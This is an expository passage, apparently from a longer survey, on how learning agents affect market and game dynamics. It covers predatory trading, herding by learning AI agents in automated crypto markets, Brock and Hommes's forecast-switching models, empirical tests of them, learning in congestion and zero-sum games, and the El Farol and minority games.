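| 18 | 9 | 113.1 | 113.3 | 0.3 |

Each predator wants to buy back before the others push the price up, so with more predators the buying starts sooner. This protection disappears if they collude, because two predators would then behave like one and drive the price down to 100. Agents might not need an agreement to collude, since Dou, Goldstein and Ji have simulated learning traders that do so without one. However many predators compete, the forced sellers still earn less than they would from a secret, orderly sale, because the price drops sooner.

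Predation doesn't happen if the healthy traders have enough unused capacity, because they compete to buy from the start and the price rises. With 27 traders, this requires each to have filled less than about 65% of its capacity, whereas in the table each has filled 80%. But unused capacity earns nothing in calm times, so traders keep too little of it. If there is a 10% chance that one of three traders will have to sell everything, and positions stay secret, each fills about 97% of its capacity. Brunnermeier and Pedersen argue that predation must therefore happen sometimes in any equilibrium.

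They also show how failures can spread. When people in the market expect more traders to fail, the price falls further and each of the other traders needs more wealth to survive. In one example, a loss suffered by one of six traders can cause three more to fail, or none, depending on what everybody expects.

Brunnermeier and Pedersen think large traders stabilize prices most of the time, but stop doing so when someone urgently needs to sell.

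### Riding the herd in an automated market

*Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* (Aldridge, 2026) studies agents that learn which way to trade. They trade cryptocurrencies with a pool, a program that holds reserves of two assets and sets their price by a formula. Buying an asset from the pool raises its price. Herd-followers buy after the price rises and sell after it falls, so each new price movement is the effect of their trades plus the effect of random news.

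Suppose the push is as large as one standard deviation of the news. It continues the last movement in a market full of herd-followers and reverses it in an equally large market full of contrarians. Over a long period, the push is upward half the time and downward half the time in both markets, so volatility, trading volume and the frequency of large losses are identical.

The order of the movements is very different. In the herding market, 84% of falls are followed by another fall, compared with 16% in the other market. Stress episodes, defined as any unbroken run of falls, last 6.3 periods on average under herding and 1.2 otherwise. The averages are closer, at 1.7 and 1.04, when Aldridge counts only falls larger than one standard deviation of the news and sets the push at 0.8 standard deviations.

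A regulator therefore can't tell from volatility whether the agents in a market amplify its movements or resist them, but could count how often two successive movements go in the same direction. By Aldridge's bound, 27 observations are enough to identify the feedback with at most a 5% chance of error when the push is one standard deviation, and about 2,700 are enough when it is a tenth of a standard deviation.

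Aldridge then adds profit-seeking agents, which learn whether to trade with the herd, trade against it or stay out. They open a position in one period and close it in the next. Trading against the herd loses money even before fees, because the herd's orders move the price against the agent before it can close its position. This is true whatever the other agents do, so staying out strictly dominates trading against the herd.

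Riding becomes more profitable as more agents do it, because their orders make a new trend more likely to continue. In one example, a lone rider would earn 0.185 per unit traded and pay a fee of 0.2, so it would stay out. If all the available agents ride, each earns 0.216, which covers the fee. The outcome depends on how many agents ride when learning begins. If 15% ride at first, the share drops to about 1%, but if 40% do, it rises to 98%. Runs of falling prices last 2.6 periods on average with the herd alone and almost 3.6 when nearly all the available agents ride, compared with 2 if price movements were independent.

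The result that nobody trades against the crowd depends heavily on two assumptions: the price has no fundamental value to return to, and traders must close every position after one period. Friedman's speculator, who buys something cheap and waits, therefore cannot exist in this market. Aldridge acknowledges that traders who compare the pool's price with an outside price could trade against the crowd.

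Market makers, firms that earn a spread (a small payment on each unit traded), can also take the other side of the herd's trades. They lose money when the trend continues, but the spread can more than cover the loss. In Aldridge's example, they bring the average run of price falls back down from 2.6 periods to 2.

This stability is fragile because market makers, who resist trends, make the business safer for one another, while riders make it riskier. The herd in the example trades 0.3 units per period. When the riders' capital passes 0.51 on the same scale, the market makers all leave at once, and the average run of falls jumps from 3.0 periods to 3.4. They return only when the riders' capital drops below 0.21. Paying market makers more raises both thresholds, and a fee on riders can drive the riders away.

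The evidence from real markets is limited. Aldridge and colleagues trained agents on almost two years of hourly prices for three cryptocurrencies, but they trained each kind of agent separately, and the agents' trades did not affect the price. The price data show no clear sign of feedback from one hour to the next. Hours with losses above 2% cluster more than they would by chance, but Aldridge attributes this to alternating calm and turbulent periods, which the theory leaves out.

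The theory gives a reason to distrust tests that examine one agent at a time. A herd-follower that sells half of its maximum position after each fall can never have a stress episode of its own longer than two periods, even if it helps to prolong the market's stress. An agent that maximizes its returns may seem stabilizing when tested alone but learn to trade with the herd once they share a market.

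### When the followers learn too

In each of these models, traders with foresight profit at the expense of somebody who doesn't adapt. De Long's followers pay 20 for something worth 10, and Abreu and Brunnermeier's overconfident traders never doubt the new era. Brunnermeier and Pedersen's forced seller must sell, while their long-term investors could profit from the price swing but, by assumption, lack the skill or time to predict it. If these investors learned to expect the recovery, they would pay more than 100 at the bottom, and the overshoot would shrink.

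In De Long's formula, if the followers gradually learn and β falls from 0.5 to 0.25, the price falls from 20 to 13.3 and their expected loss falls from 100 to 11. At a β of 0.1, the price is 11.1 and the loss is 1.2. Partial learning therefore removes most of the overshoot, but also most of the incentive to learn more, since small losses are hard to distinguish from bad luck. Learning may be slow in any case, because bubbles can be years apart, each looks different, and new investors who have never seen one keep arriving.

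In Aldridge's market, a modest amount of learning can have a large effect. If a third of the herd stopped following, a rider could earn at most 0.14 per unit, which is less than the fee of 0.2, so all the riders would leave. The average run of falls would then shorten to 2.4 periods.

It is less clear what happens if all traders become rational. *Bubbles and Crashes* (Levin, 2006) describes the "no-trade" theorem, under which speculative bubbles can't exist among rational traders who started with the same beliefs, even if they later receive different information. Roughly, a rational buyer would wonder why a rational seller wanted to sell. But *A Robust Model of Bubbles With Multidimensional Uncertainty* (Doblas-Madrid, 2012) adapts Abreu and Brunnermeier's model to have only rational traders, and bubbles still form. Traders knowingly overpay for the chance to sell to somebody else at a higher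 price. This version also addresses the criticism that prices in earlier models barely respond to sales.

Foresight among short-term traders can also dampen price swings. In *Beliefs Aggregation and Return Predictability* (2023), traders may all agree that an asset is worth $30 and still pay less, because they expect to disagree about it later. This makes prices fluctuate less, contrary to Keynes's view that short-term speculation makes them more volatile.

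Some traders cannot learn to stop following the crowd. A loss limit that forces a sale creates positive feedback no matter how intelligent the trader is. Aldridge's herd-followers get a bonus in their reward for trading with the latest movement, and if the bonus is large enough, they will keep doing it no matter how much money they lose.

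## Theory: agents that switch to whichever forecasting rule has paid best

In most of the models above, traders never change how they forecast, however much money they lose. In the 1990s, economists William Brock and Cars Hommes modeled traders who choose among several forecasting rules, tending to use whichever has recently earned the most. They found that this switching can cause endless price swings, even though traders abandon rules that lose money. The swings are more likely when traders respond more strongly to differences in profit.

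### An accurate forecast that people stop buying

*A Rational Route to Randomness* (Brock and Hommes, 1997) models a market for a farm product that takes one period to grow and cannot be stored. The market has negative feedback. Producers can either pay for a forecast that is always right or assume for free that the last price will repeat.

*Heterogeneous Agent Models* (Hommes, 2005) gives a numerical example. Producers grow 1.35 more units for each increase of 1 in the price they expect, and consumers buy 0.5 fewer units for each increase of 1 in the actual price. If all producers expect the last price to continue, a price 1 above equilibrium leads them to grow 1.35 extra units, which consumers will buy only at a price 2.7 below equilibrium. The next price is 7.3 above it, and the swings keep growing. They shrink only if more than 31% of producers buy the accurate forecast.

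Brock and Hommes assume that producers choose by a logit rule, a standard formula for choices among a few options:

share buying = e^(β × net profit with forecast) / (e^(β × net profit with forecast) + e^(β × profit without it))

Both profits are from the latest period, and net profit is what remains after paying for the forecast. The intensity of choice, β, measures how strongly people move toward the rule that has recently paid best. At β = 0 they ignore profits and split evenly. When β is large, nearly all choose the more profitable rule, even if it is only slightly better. β can be low because people see each rule's profits only roughly.

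In the example, the accurate forecast costs 1 and earns 0.675 × (latest price change)² more than the free one, so it is worth buying only when the price moves by more than 1.22. When the price is steady, the two forecasts are identical and the accurate one is a waste of money. The share buying it is then 1 / (1 + e^β), which gives the following results:

| β | Share buying when the price is steady | Size of each small error relative to the last | What the price does |
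|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.57 | Settles |
| 0.5 | 38% | 0.83 | Settles |
| 1 | 27% | 1.14 | Alternates between 0.29 too high and 0.29 too low |
| 5 | 0.7% | 2.63 | Moves chaotically |

The price stops settling at a β of about 0.78, where the share of buyers falls below 31%.

At β = 5, a price that starts 0.1 above its steady level moves to 0.26 below it, then 0.68 above and then 1.22 below. By then almost all agents buy the accurate forecast, and the next price is within 0.001 of the steady level. Two periods later, fewer than 1% still buy it, and the errors start to grow again. How long the calm lasts depends on exactly how close the price came to the steady level, which helps to explain why the pattern never repeats.

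Agents who pay for the accurate forecast steady the price for everyone, including those who don't pay, which weakens the incentive to buy it. *Rational Routes to Randomness* (Brock and Hommes, 1995), a working paper, claims more generally that cycles and chaos can arise if at least one available rule drives the price toward its steady level and at least one drives it away.

Whether switching dampens or amplifies the swings here depends on what it is compared with. If half the producers always bought the forecast, the price would settle, so fast switching is worse than that. If nobody ever bought it, the errors would grow without limit, whereas switching brings producers back to the accurate forecast when the errors become expensive.

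### Fundamentalists and trend followers

*Heterogeneous beliefs and routes to chaos in a simple asset pricing model* (Brock and Hommes, 1998) applies the same idea to the asset market, where feedback is positive. Fundamentalists pay for research and trend followers don't. In this model, trend followers expect the price's next distance from fundamental value to be g times the last one they saw. The actual distance is then

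new distance = share of trend followers × g / (1 + interest rate) × last distance

If g is less than 1 plus the interest rate, the distance shrinks even when everyone follows the trend. If g is higher, the outcome depends on the intensity of choice. If g exceeds the square of 1 plus the interest rate, the price may diverge to infinity.

Hommes uses an interest rate of 10%, a g of 1.2 and a research cost of 1. Trend followers can then push the price away from fundamental value only if they make up more than 11/12 of the market. Near fundamental value the two forecasts are almost the same, so few people pay for research. When β is above about 2.4, fewer than 1/12 do, and the price settles above or below fundamental value. When the price is too high, the asset pays a poor return for its price, so fundamentalists make money by betting against it, but not enough to cover the cost of research.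 When β is above about 3.3, the price cycles instead of settling, and at still higher values of β it becomes chaotic. Small random disturbances can also make the price jump between too high and too low.

Hommes reports that giving traders more memory has much the same effect as raising the intensity of choice, β. Traders in this model add up past profits, giving older ones less weight, so the cost of research also adds up over a long calm period. If each period counts half as much as the one after it, the accumulated cost is twice the cost for one period, and the β at which the price leaves its fundamental value falls from 2.4 to 1.2.

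The instability can arise without research costs. In another example, fundamentalists pay nothing for their forecasts and compete with optimists, who always expect the price to be 0.2 above fundamental value, and pessimists, who always expect it to be 0.2 below. With fast enough switching, the price cycles around fundamental value forever. As β goes to infinity, the cycle lasts four periods and all three groups earn the same average profit. The traders with mistaken beliefs then don't become poorer than the fundamentalists, so Friedman's selection process doesn't eliminate them.

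When Hommes adds trend following to these biases, the cycles can become chaotic. Prices alternate irregularly between staying near fundamental value and rising and suddenly crashing. Hommes also tested predicting returns from similar past patterns. This worked well when the market had no random noise, but quickly became less accurate as noise was added. Switching can therefore make a market harder to predict as well as more volatile.

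### How one forecaster can tip a market

A market with six forecasters shows how much a single switch can matter. The dividend is again 3 and the interest rate 5%, so the fundamental value is 60. Five forecasters follow the trend, predicting the last price plus 1.2 times its last change. The sixth always predicts 60.

Suppose the price has been 60 and some accident moves it to 61. The trend followers predict 61 + 1.2 × 1 = 62.2. The average of the six forecasts is 61.83, so the next price is (61.83 + 3) / 1.05 = 61.75. In general, if x is the price's distance from 60 and n is the share of trend followers,

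new x = n × (2.2 × last x − 1.2 × the x before that) / 1.05

To see whether the swings grow, look for solutions in which x is multiplied by the same number λ every period. This requires

λ² − (2.2n / 1.05) × λ + 1.2n / 1.05 = 0

With five or six trend followers, both solutions for λ are complex, so the price swings around 60. Every two periods, the size of the swings changes by a factor of 1.2n / 1.05, the product of the two solutions. With five trend followers, this factor is 5/6 × 1.2 / 1.05, or about 0.95, so the swings shrink by 2.4% per period. With six, it is 1.2 / 1.05, or about 1.14, so they grow by 6.9% per period.

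The sixth forecaster has a good reason to switch, because it predicted 60 for period 3 while the trend followers predicted 62.2, which was much closer to the actual price of 62.1. The table shows what happens if it stays with 60 and what happens if it joins the trend followers at that point.

| Period | Price if the sixth keeps predicting 60 | Price if it switches after period 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.0 | 61.0 |
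| 2 | 61.7 | 61.7 |
| 3 | 62.1 | 62.1 |
| 4 | 62.0 | 62.4 |
| 7 | 59.8 | 62.8 |
| 10 | 58.2 | 62.0 |
| 17 | 61.5 | 55.7 |
| 22 | 59.1 | 52.1 |
| 30 | 61.1 | 63.9 |
| 38 | 59.1 | 82.6 |

If the sixth forecaster had kept predicting 60, it would have been more accurate than the trend followers in periods 6 and 7. After it switches, a prediction of 60 would have been more accurate than the trend rule in only three of the periods from 5 to 30, around when the price crosses 60. Switching makes the trend rule more accurate, so a forecaster that checks its results will rarely find a reason to switch back. The arithmetic is the same whether the forecasters are people or language models.

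A single forecaster's switch can make the swings start to grow only because five out of six forecasters were already following the trend, just below the 7/8 of the market above which swings grow. Among 1,000 forecasters, one switch would have this effect only if exactly 875 were already following the trend, and the swings would then grow by less than 0.1% per period. But the other forecasters see the same results, so many may switch at once.

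The growth also can't continue forever. If all six kept to the trend rule, the price would fall below zero in the swing after period 38, so some would have to change their forecasts before then.

### When switching steadies prices

In the farm market, the price settles however fast producers switch if the accurate forecast is free, because at least half of them then use it from the first period on. If the forecast isn't free, the stability of the steady price depends on its cost multiplied by β, which measures how responsive producers are to profits. A technology that halved the cost of good forecasts but made producers twice as responsive would leave the steady price as stable as before. AI might plausibly do both, since it could make analysis cheaper and the results of different rules easier to compare.

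Cheap research protects less reliably in the asset market, where predicting the next price also requires knowing what the other traders believe. Hommes considers perfect knowledge of those beliefs highly unrealistic.

Slow or noisy switching is also stabilizing in these examples, because some people keep using the steadying rule even when it has recently paid a little less. Hommes interprets a higher intensity of choice as greater rationality in choosing among rules, so these examples count against the view that more rational agents make markets calmer. But slow switching helps only if enough people already use a steadying rule.

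The swings in the six-forecaster market would die out even if all six forecasters followed the trend, as long as their trend rule was weak, predicting a further change of less than 1.05 times the last one.

Stability also depends on which forecasting rules are available. *Local convergence properties of a cobweb model with rationally heterogeneous expectations* (Branch, 2002) gives producers in the 1997 market a third option, an adaptive forecast based on older prices as well as the latest one. If this forecast is free and puts enough weight on past prices, it can stabilize an otherwise unstable market. Naimzada and Pireddu (2020) found that adding perfectly informed producers to a similar market makes the steady price stable under a wider range of conditions, but also makes chaos and several different long-run outcomes possible.

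### Whether the data can test these models

The main objection to this kind of theory is that it can explain almost anything. The modeler chooses how many rules there are, what each one predicts, how long traders remember and how fast they switch. *Behavioural breaks in the heterogeneous agent model* (2012), which uses the Brock and Hommes framework, concedes that all such models have "too many degrees of freedom". The same price history can also support different explanations. Most researchers in this tradition attribute the stock market boom of the 1990s to trend followers. *Rational Speculators, Contrarians and Excess Volatility* (Lof, 2013) fits a model with fundamentalists, rational speculators and contrarians to American stock prices, and finds that contrarians could help to explain the same boom.

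A close fit is therefore weak evidence. Kukacka and Barunik (2017), in *Estimation of financial agent-based models with simulated maximum likelihood*, reviewed earlier estimates and found that most explained 70% to 97% of the variation in the data, a fit they called "almost suspiciously good".

The best reply is to use very few rules and estimate them from real prices. Boswijk, Hommes and Manzan did this in *Behavioral Heterogeneity in Stock Prices*, using annual American data from 1871 to 2003. They measured the gap between the price-dividend ratio and its fundamental level, and modeled two groups with different expectations about that gap. They estimated that one group expected the gap to be 0.76 times the last one it had seen, while the other, trend-following group expected it to be 1.14 times as large, a statistically significant difference. Before the 1990s, the trend-following group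 never dominated for more than two years in a row, but it dominated for several years in the late 1990s.

Boswijk and colleagues assume that trend followers know the fundamental value but expect the price to move further from it. Surveys give this some support. The paper cites one in which half of individual investors thought the stock market was overvalued at the start of 2000, but many kept buying because they didn't expect a correction soon.

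Hommes and in 't Veld (2017) repeated the exercise in *Booms, busts and behavioural heterogeneity in stock prices*, using quarterly data from 1950 to 2016. The two groups again differed significantly: one expected the gap between the price and its fundamental level to shrink to 0.94 times its last value, and the other expected it to grow to 1.02 times. Hommes and in 't Veld conclude that switching strongly amplified the internet bubble, when prices reached almost 90 times annual dividends, compared with a fundamental level of about 30.

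Their estimates imply a more modest effect. Even if everyone followed the trend, the gap would grow by only 1.5% per quarter. The price was about 60 times dividends in the third quarter of 1997, and at that rate it would have reached only about 65 times dividends by early 2000. If the price had instead moved back toward fundamental value at a constant rate, it would have fallen to about 53. Trend following can account for the difference between 53 and 65, but the rest of the rise to almost 90 has to come from shocks the model doesn't explain.

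It is also unclear whether the switching model is better than a much simpler one in which the gap always shrinks at the same rate. Both explain about 94% of the variation. One test favors the switching model, but two standard criteria that penalize extra parameters favor the simple one, one of them only barely.

The intensity of choice is even harder to estimate. Neither study found it to be significantly different from zero, nor did Kukacka and Barunik for major world markets. Hommes and in 't Veld showed that this is only weak evidence against switching. They generated 10,000 artificial price histories from their own switching model, each as long as the real one, and the test failed to detect switching in any of them. With 5,000 quarters of data, it would detect switching 69% of the time. Stock prices therefore provide reasonable evidence that traders use different rules, but almost none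 about how fast they switch, which in the theory determines whether the market is calm or chaotic.

Better estimation methods may eventually help, and researchers still test new ones on the Brock and Hommes model. But *Adapting Neural Posterior Estimators for Simulation-Based Inference in Agent-Based Models* (2026) estimates only the strength of the traders' trends and biases in its version of the model, not the intensity of choice.

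The theory does rule some things out. *Structural Estimation of Behavioral Heterogeneity* (2018) tested models with only fundamentalists or only trend followers on three periods of stock market history, and the data clearly rejected both kinds in every period. Hommes (2021), in *Behavioral and experimental macroeconomics and policy analysis*, accepts that there is a "wilderness of bounded rationality", meaning that people can fall short of perfect rationality in countless ways, and responds by using only simple rules supported by both real data and laboratory experiments. In the laboratory, researchers know the fundamental value and can record every forecast, which let Anufriev and Hommes fit a switching model to people's actual predictions.

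## Theory: when learning in games settles and when it does not

Price forecasting is one case of agents learning while others are learning too. Game theory describes such situations in general. A game has players, a set of actions for each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. In a Nash equilibrium, no player could gain by being the only one to change strategy. A strategy may involve choosing actions at random, for example by tossing a coin. A learning rule specifies how a player changes strategy in response to what has happened. In some games, though not all, sensible learning rules lead to an equilibrium, so groups of adaptive agents calm down by themselves.

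### Games in which learning settles

In a congestion game, people choose among roads or other resources that get worse as more people use them. Suppose ten drivers choose between two roads, and each road takes as many minutes as it has drivers. If six are on one road and four on the other, a driver who switches from the busier road saves a minute.

Each road can be assigned the sum 1 + 2 + 3 and so on, up to its number of drivers. The two roads' sums add up to 21 + 10 = 31 before the switch and 15 + 15 = 30 after it, so the total falls by exactly what the driver saved. Every switch that helps a driver lowers this total, which cannot fall forever, so the switching must end. Games with such a total are called potential games.

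The argument requires drivers to move one at a time. Palaiopanos, Panageas and Piliouras (2017), in *Multiplicative Weights Update with Constant Step-Size in Congestion Games*, give the simplest example of how it fails when drivers move at the same time. Two drivers on the same road both switch to the empty one, then both switch back, and they repeat this forever.

A second favorable result is weaker but holds in every game. A player's regret is how much better it would have done, on average, with the best single action in hindsight. No-regret learners drive their regret toward zero whatever the other players do. If all players learn this way, the overall frequencies of their joint actions approach the set of coarse correlated equilibria. These are probability distributions over combinations of actions under which no player would gain, on average, by committing in advance to one fixed action.

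This is a weak standard. *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) points out that such an equilibrium can consist entirely of actions that are worse than some alternative no matter what the other players do. The standard also concerns only average play, which can settle even while the players' actions keep changing.

Matching pennies shows how. Two players each choose heads or tails. The matcher wins 1 from the opponent if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. In equilibrium both play heads half the time. Mertikopoulos and colleagues study a family of no-regret rules in which players adjust continuously. Under the best-known of these rules, the product of the four probabilities (heads and tails for each player) never changes. If the matcher starts at 80% heads and the opponent at 50%, they go round this loop:

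| Point in the loop | Matcher plays heads | Opponent plays heads |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 80% | 50% |
| One quarter | 50% | 20% |
| Halfway | 20% | 50% |
| Three quarters | 50% | 80% |
| Full loop | 80% | 50% |

Each player plays heads 50% of the time over the loop and wins nothing on average, as in equilibrium. But the loop never shrinks when the players adjust continuously, and it widens when they adjust in fixed steps.

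Mertikopoulos and colleagues prove that play keeps returning close to where it started in every two-player zero-sum game (one player's gain is the other's loss) that has an equilibrium in which both players use all their actions. This holds even if the players use different learning rules within the family. Play can converge only if the game has a single equilibrium and neither player randomizes in it.

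### Learning too fast for the traffic

A good average may be enough for a gambler, but not on a road, where two days of half-full lanes are much better than one empty day and one jam, even though the average traffic is the same.

Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues (2019), in *The route to chaos in routing games*, study a large population of drivers who choose between two roads every day. Each driver gives each road a weight and chooses at random in proportion to the weights. After each day, all drivers multiply each road's weight by (1 − ε)^(travel time), where ε is the speed of learning. Let b be the share of drivers on the first road at which both roads take equally long. Then

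new share = share / (share + (1 − share) × e^(a × (share − b)))

where a is the number of cars times ln(1/(1 − ε)), if travel times are scaled suitably. The balance is stable only while a is below 2 / (b(1 − b)). More cars and faster learning have the same effect, since both make the drivers' joint reaction to a given imbalance larger. When the reaction is too large, it creates a bigger imbalance on the other road.

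Suppose the roads are identical, each car on a road adds half a second to the trip, and each second of travel time cuts a road's weight by 1%. The limit is then 796 cars.

| Cars | Share of drivers on the first road | Average travel time compared with an even split |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | Settles at 50% | The same |
| 1,000 | Alternates between 14% and 86% | 51% longer |
| 2,000 | Alternates between 0.7% and 99.3% | 97% longer |

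With 2,000 cars, the average trip takes 986 seconds. A driver who ignored all the information and took the same road every day would average 500. The learners do so badly because they never reduce their learning speed, so the no-regret guarantee doesn't apply to them.

The limit rises to about 8,000 cars if either drivers learn at a tenth of the speed or a random tenth of them reconsider on any given day. Drivers could also learn more and more slowly over time, but Chotibut and colleagues warn that the guarantee may take effect only after a very long period of instability. If traffic keeps growing, it may never take effect.

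When the roads differ, the swings can be more complicated. A 70–30 balance becomes unstable at about 950 cars. With 2,000 cars, drivers who start evenly split end up in a three-day cycle, with 13%, almost 100% and 97% of them on the first road. The average is still 70%. Chotibut and colleagues prove that any uneven balance leads to chaos once there is enough traffic. Their definition of chaos requires only that many starting points never settle into a cycle, so others can still lead to a regular cycle like this one. But in their simulations of a 70–30 balance, the typical path also becomes chaotic at some traffic levels, having followed two-day and four-day cycles at lower ones.

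Small details of the learning rule can determine whether learning settles. Palaiopanos and colleagues prove that it settles in every congestion game if agents multiply each weight by 1 − ε × cost instead of (1 − ε)^cost. The two formulas are almost identical when ε is small. However, the first works only if ε × cost stays below 1, so agents must learn more slowly when traffic is heavier.

### Why no simple rule works in every game

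*Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2003) proves that no smooth, deterministic, uncoupled learning rule reaches equilibrium in every game, even if we consider only games with exactly one equilibrium. A rule is uncoupled if each player adjusts using its own payoffs and everybody's current strategies, but not the other players' payoffs.

One example has three players in a ring, each of whom wants to choose differently from the next. In equilibrium they all randomize 50–50. Suppose the first player drifts to choosing one option 51% of the time while the others stay at 50%. In a nearly identical game, where only the third player's payoffs differ, 51% is the first player's equilibrium strategy. Since the first player can't see those payoffs, a rule that works in both games has to keep the first player at 51% in the original game too.

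The same is true of the other two players, so nobody corrects their own drift. The growth rates of small errors in the system's three independent directions therefore add up to zero. If errors shrink in one direction, they must grow in another, which makes the equilibrium unstable.

Hart and Mas-Colell assume nothing about how rational the players are, so intelligence alone doesn't remove the obstacle, but information about opponents' payoffs can. Some uncoupled rules reach equilibrium in certain families of games, including two-player zero-sum games, where knowing your own payoffs tells you your opponent's. Matching pennies is one of these games, but the rules that loop endlessly in it are different from the ones that converge. *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* shows that players who sometimes move at random and remember the last two periods can find an equilibrium in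 which no player randomizes, if the game has one.

### Memory, conflict and the number of players

Yuzuru Sato, Eizo Akiyama and Doyne Farmer showed in 2002 that learning can be chaotic even in rock-paper-scissors, as *The Nash Equilibrium Revisited* (2007) recounts. In the zero-sum version, play can be simple or complex depending on where it starts. According to *Stability and Diversity in Collective Adaptation*, if the players gradually forget past results, chaos can occur only when their payoffs for a tie add up to more than zero.

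To find out whether such games are unusual, Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, generated two-player games at random, with 50 possible moves for each player. Each player keeps a score for every move:

new score = (1 − α) × old score + latest payoff

Here α is the rate of forgetting. Players choose moves by the same logit formula as Brock and Hommes's traders, favoring those with high scores with intensity of choice β. A third number, Γ, measures how the players' payoffs are related. It is −1 in a zero-sum game, zero if the payoffs are unrelated, and positive if the players tend to gain together.

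Sanders, Galla and Farmer (2016), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, extended this to more players. The typical results depend on the players' interests and on how fast they forget relative to β:

| Players' interests | Fast forgetting (high α/β) | Slow forgetting (low α/β) |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned (Γ above 0) | One stable outcome | Many possible stable outcomes |
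| Partly opposed (Γ between −1 and 0) | One stable outcome | Cycles or chaos |
| Fully opposed, two players (Γ = −1) | One stable outcome | One stable outcome, unless they forget nothing |
| Fully opposed, three or more players | One stable outcome | Cycles or chaos |

Conflict therefore makes chaos possible, but more conflict doesn't always mean more chaos. Between two players, the chaotic region is largest when their payoffs are almost unrelated, and it disappears when their payoffs are exactly opposed and their learning involves any forgetting.

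Long memory is destabilizing here because players add up past payoffs. A move that earns 1 more than another in every round eventually leads by 1/α, which is 10 points if α is 0.1 and 100 points if α is 0.01. Players with long memories therefore respond very strongly to a small but steady advantage. If they averaged past payoffs instead, the length of their memory would no longer affect the stability condition when learning is slow. An engineer who gives an agent a longer memory would need to know whether the agent adds or averages its payoffs.

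When payoffs are unrelated, Sanders and colleagues find that learning settles only if α/β exceeds √(e × (number of players − 1)). The last column below uses β = 0.05, the value in their simulations.

| Players | α/β needed | Longest half-life of memory that still settles |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.65 | 8.1 rounds |
| 3 | 2.33 | 5.6 rounds |
| 5 | 3.30 | 3.8 rounds |
| 10 | 4.95 | 2.4 rounds |

The formula assumes a very large number of possible moves. Simulations with five players could include only four moves per player, and they matched the formula only roughly.

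Galla and Farmer cite laboratory data in which people's α/β was about 0.03, which would put them deep in the unstable region unless the game was close to zero-sum. But those experiments used games with few moves, and the estimates varied a lot between games.

They also conjecture that some games are unlearnable, meaning that any learning method, however smart, would end in the most complicated kind of chaos they found. A careful observer can learn to predict play that follows a simple cycle, but would need an unrealistic amount of past data to predict this chaos. They haven't proved the conjecture, and it concerns agents that learn only from past play.

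### A crowded bar and the minority game

In many settings, agents mainly want to avoid doing what everyone else does. The economist Brian Arthur's *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality* (1994) uses the example of El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe. Each week, 100 people decide whether to go, and the evening is enjoyable only if fewer than 60 come. They can't talk to each other and know only past attendance. Any forecast that everyone shares will be wrong, because if everyone expects a quiet night, for example, they will all go.

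Arthur gave each simulated person several simple forecasting rules, such as "the same as last week" or "the average of the last four weeks". Each person used whichever of their rules had been most accurate. Average attendance converged to 60, and people quickly eliminated regular cycles by acting on them. But attendance kept fluctuating, and the set of rules in use kept changing. Arthur guessed that more intelligent forecasting would make little difference, which researchers can now test with language models.

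The minority game, devised by the physicists Damien Challet and Yi-Cheng Zhang, makes the problem easier to measure. An odd number of agents choose between two groups, and each member of the smaller group wins a point. Savit, Manuca and Riolo simulated the game with 11 to 1,001 agents in *Adaptive Competition, Market Efficiency, Phase Transitions and Spin-Glasses*. Each agent sees which group won in each of the last m rounds, so there are 2^m possible histories. Each agent also has two strategies, which are randomly generated tables that give a choice for every history, and it uses the one that would have won more often so far.

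The natural comparison is with agents who toss coins. With 101 of them, the size of a group has a standard deviation of about 5. Smaller fluctuations are better for the agents as a whole, because the winning minority is then larger. The size of the fluctuations depends mainly on the number of histories divided by the number of agents:

| Rounds of history (101 agents) | Histories per agent | Compared with tossing coins |
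|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.08 | Much worse |
| 4 | 0.16 | Worse |
| 5 | 0.32 | Better |
| 6 | 0.63 | Best in these simulations |
| 10 | 10.1 | Only a little better |

In *Percolation and depinning transitions in cut-and-paste models of adaptation*, agents begin to beat coin-tossing at a ratio of about 0.21. Savit and colleagues estimated the best ratio at about 0.5, while *Econophysics* (2009) gives a more exact 0.3374. With 1,001 agents, they would need eight rounds of history, not five, to beat coin-tossing.

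The agents do badly at low ratios because too many of them learn to make the same choice. The first time a particular history appears, they split roughly evenly. If group 1 wins, every strategy that chose group 1 for that history gains a point, so the next time the history appears, every agent that has such a strategy tends to use it. Only the quarter of agents whose two strategies both choose group 0 go there. About 76 of the 101 agents choose group 1, five standard deviations from an even split, and lose. Both choices have then won once, and the process starts again.

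With more histories, the agents' strategies differ more. *Crowd-anticrowd theory of the Minority Game* attributes the improvement to the balance between groups of agents using the same strategy and groups using the opposite one. When the groups are similar in size, their choices cancel out. With a very large number of histories, the agents' choices become almost unrelated, much as if they were tossing coins.

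In the crowded game, the last m results do not help predict the next winner, so no agent wins more than half the time. The agents together do worse than if they acted at random, even though economists would call this an efficient market. Savit and colleagues found that a slightly longer history contains useful information. An agent that remembered more than the others might exploit it, but if all the agents had longer memories, the game would change.

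Some randomness can also reduce fluctuations. In *Mixed population Minority Game with generalized strategies*, some agents don't always use their best strategy. Fluctuations can then fall below the coin-tossing level, but only if there are enough such agents.

These fluctuations are irregular, but Shalizi and Albers prove in *Symbolic Dynamics for Discrete Adaptive Games* that neither El Farol nor the minority game can produce deterministic chaos.

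### Agents that reason, talk or change the game

Most of these learners react to past results without predicting what the others will do next. On the two identical roads with 2,000 cars, a driver who foresaw the daily switch could always take the empty road and finish in about 7 seconds instead of 986. Because the feedback is negative, drivers who predict the crowd want to avoid it, and each one who does makes the swing smaller. In De Long and colleagues' market with trend followers, by contrast, traders who predicted the crowd wanted to buy before it did.

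Foresight stabilizes traffic only if drivers don't all use it in the same way. If everyone expects the others to leave the crowded road, everyone stays on it. Copies of one AI model given the same data might make this mistake more easily than a varied group of people, unless the copies deliberately randomized their choices.

Hart and Mas-Colell's theorem doesn't cover agents that know or can infer what the others want. It therefore wouldn't rule out convergence for an AI agent that could read its rivals' instructions, but convergence still wouldn't be guaranteed.

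Communication could help more directly. El Farol's customers could agree on a rota if they were allowed to talk. Even a shared signal, such as a traffic light, can coordinate players who otherwise act separately. The resulting pattern is called a correlated equilibrium, and Hart and Mas-Colell note that some uncoupled rules do lead to one.

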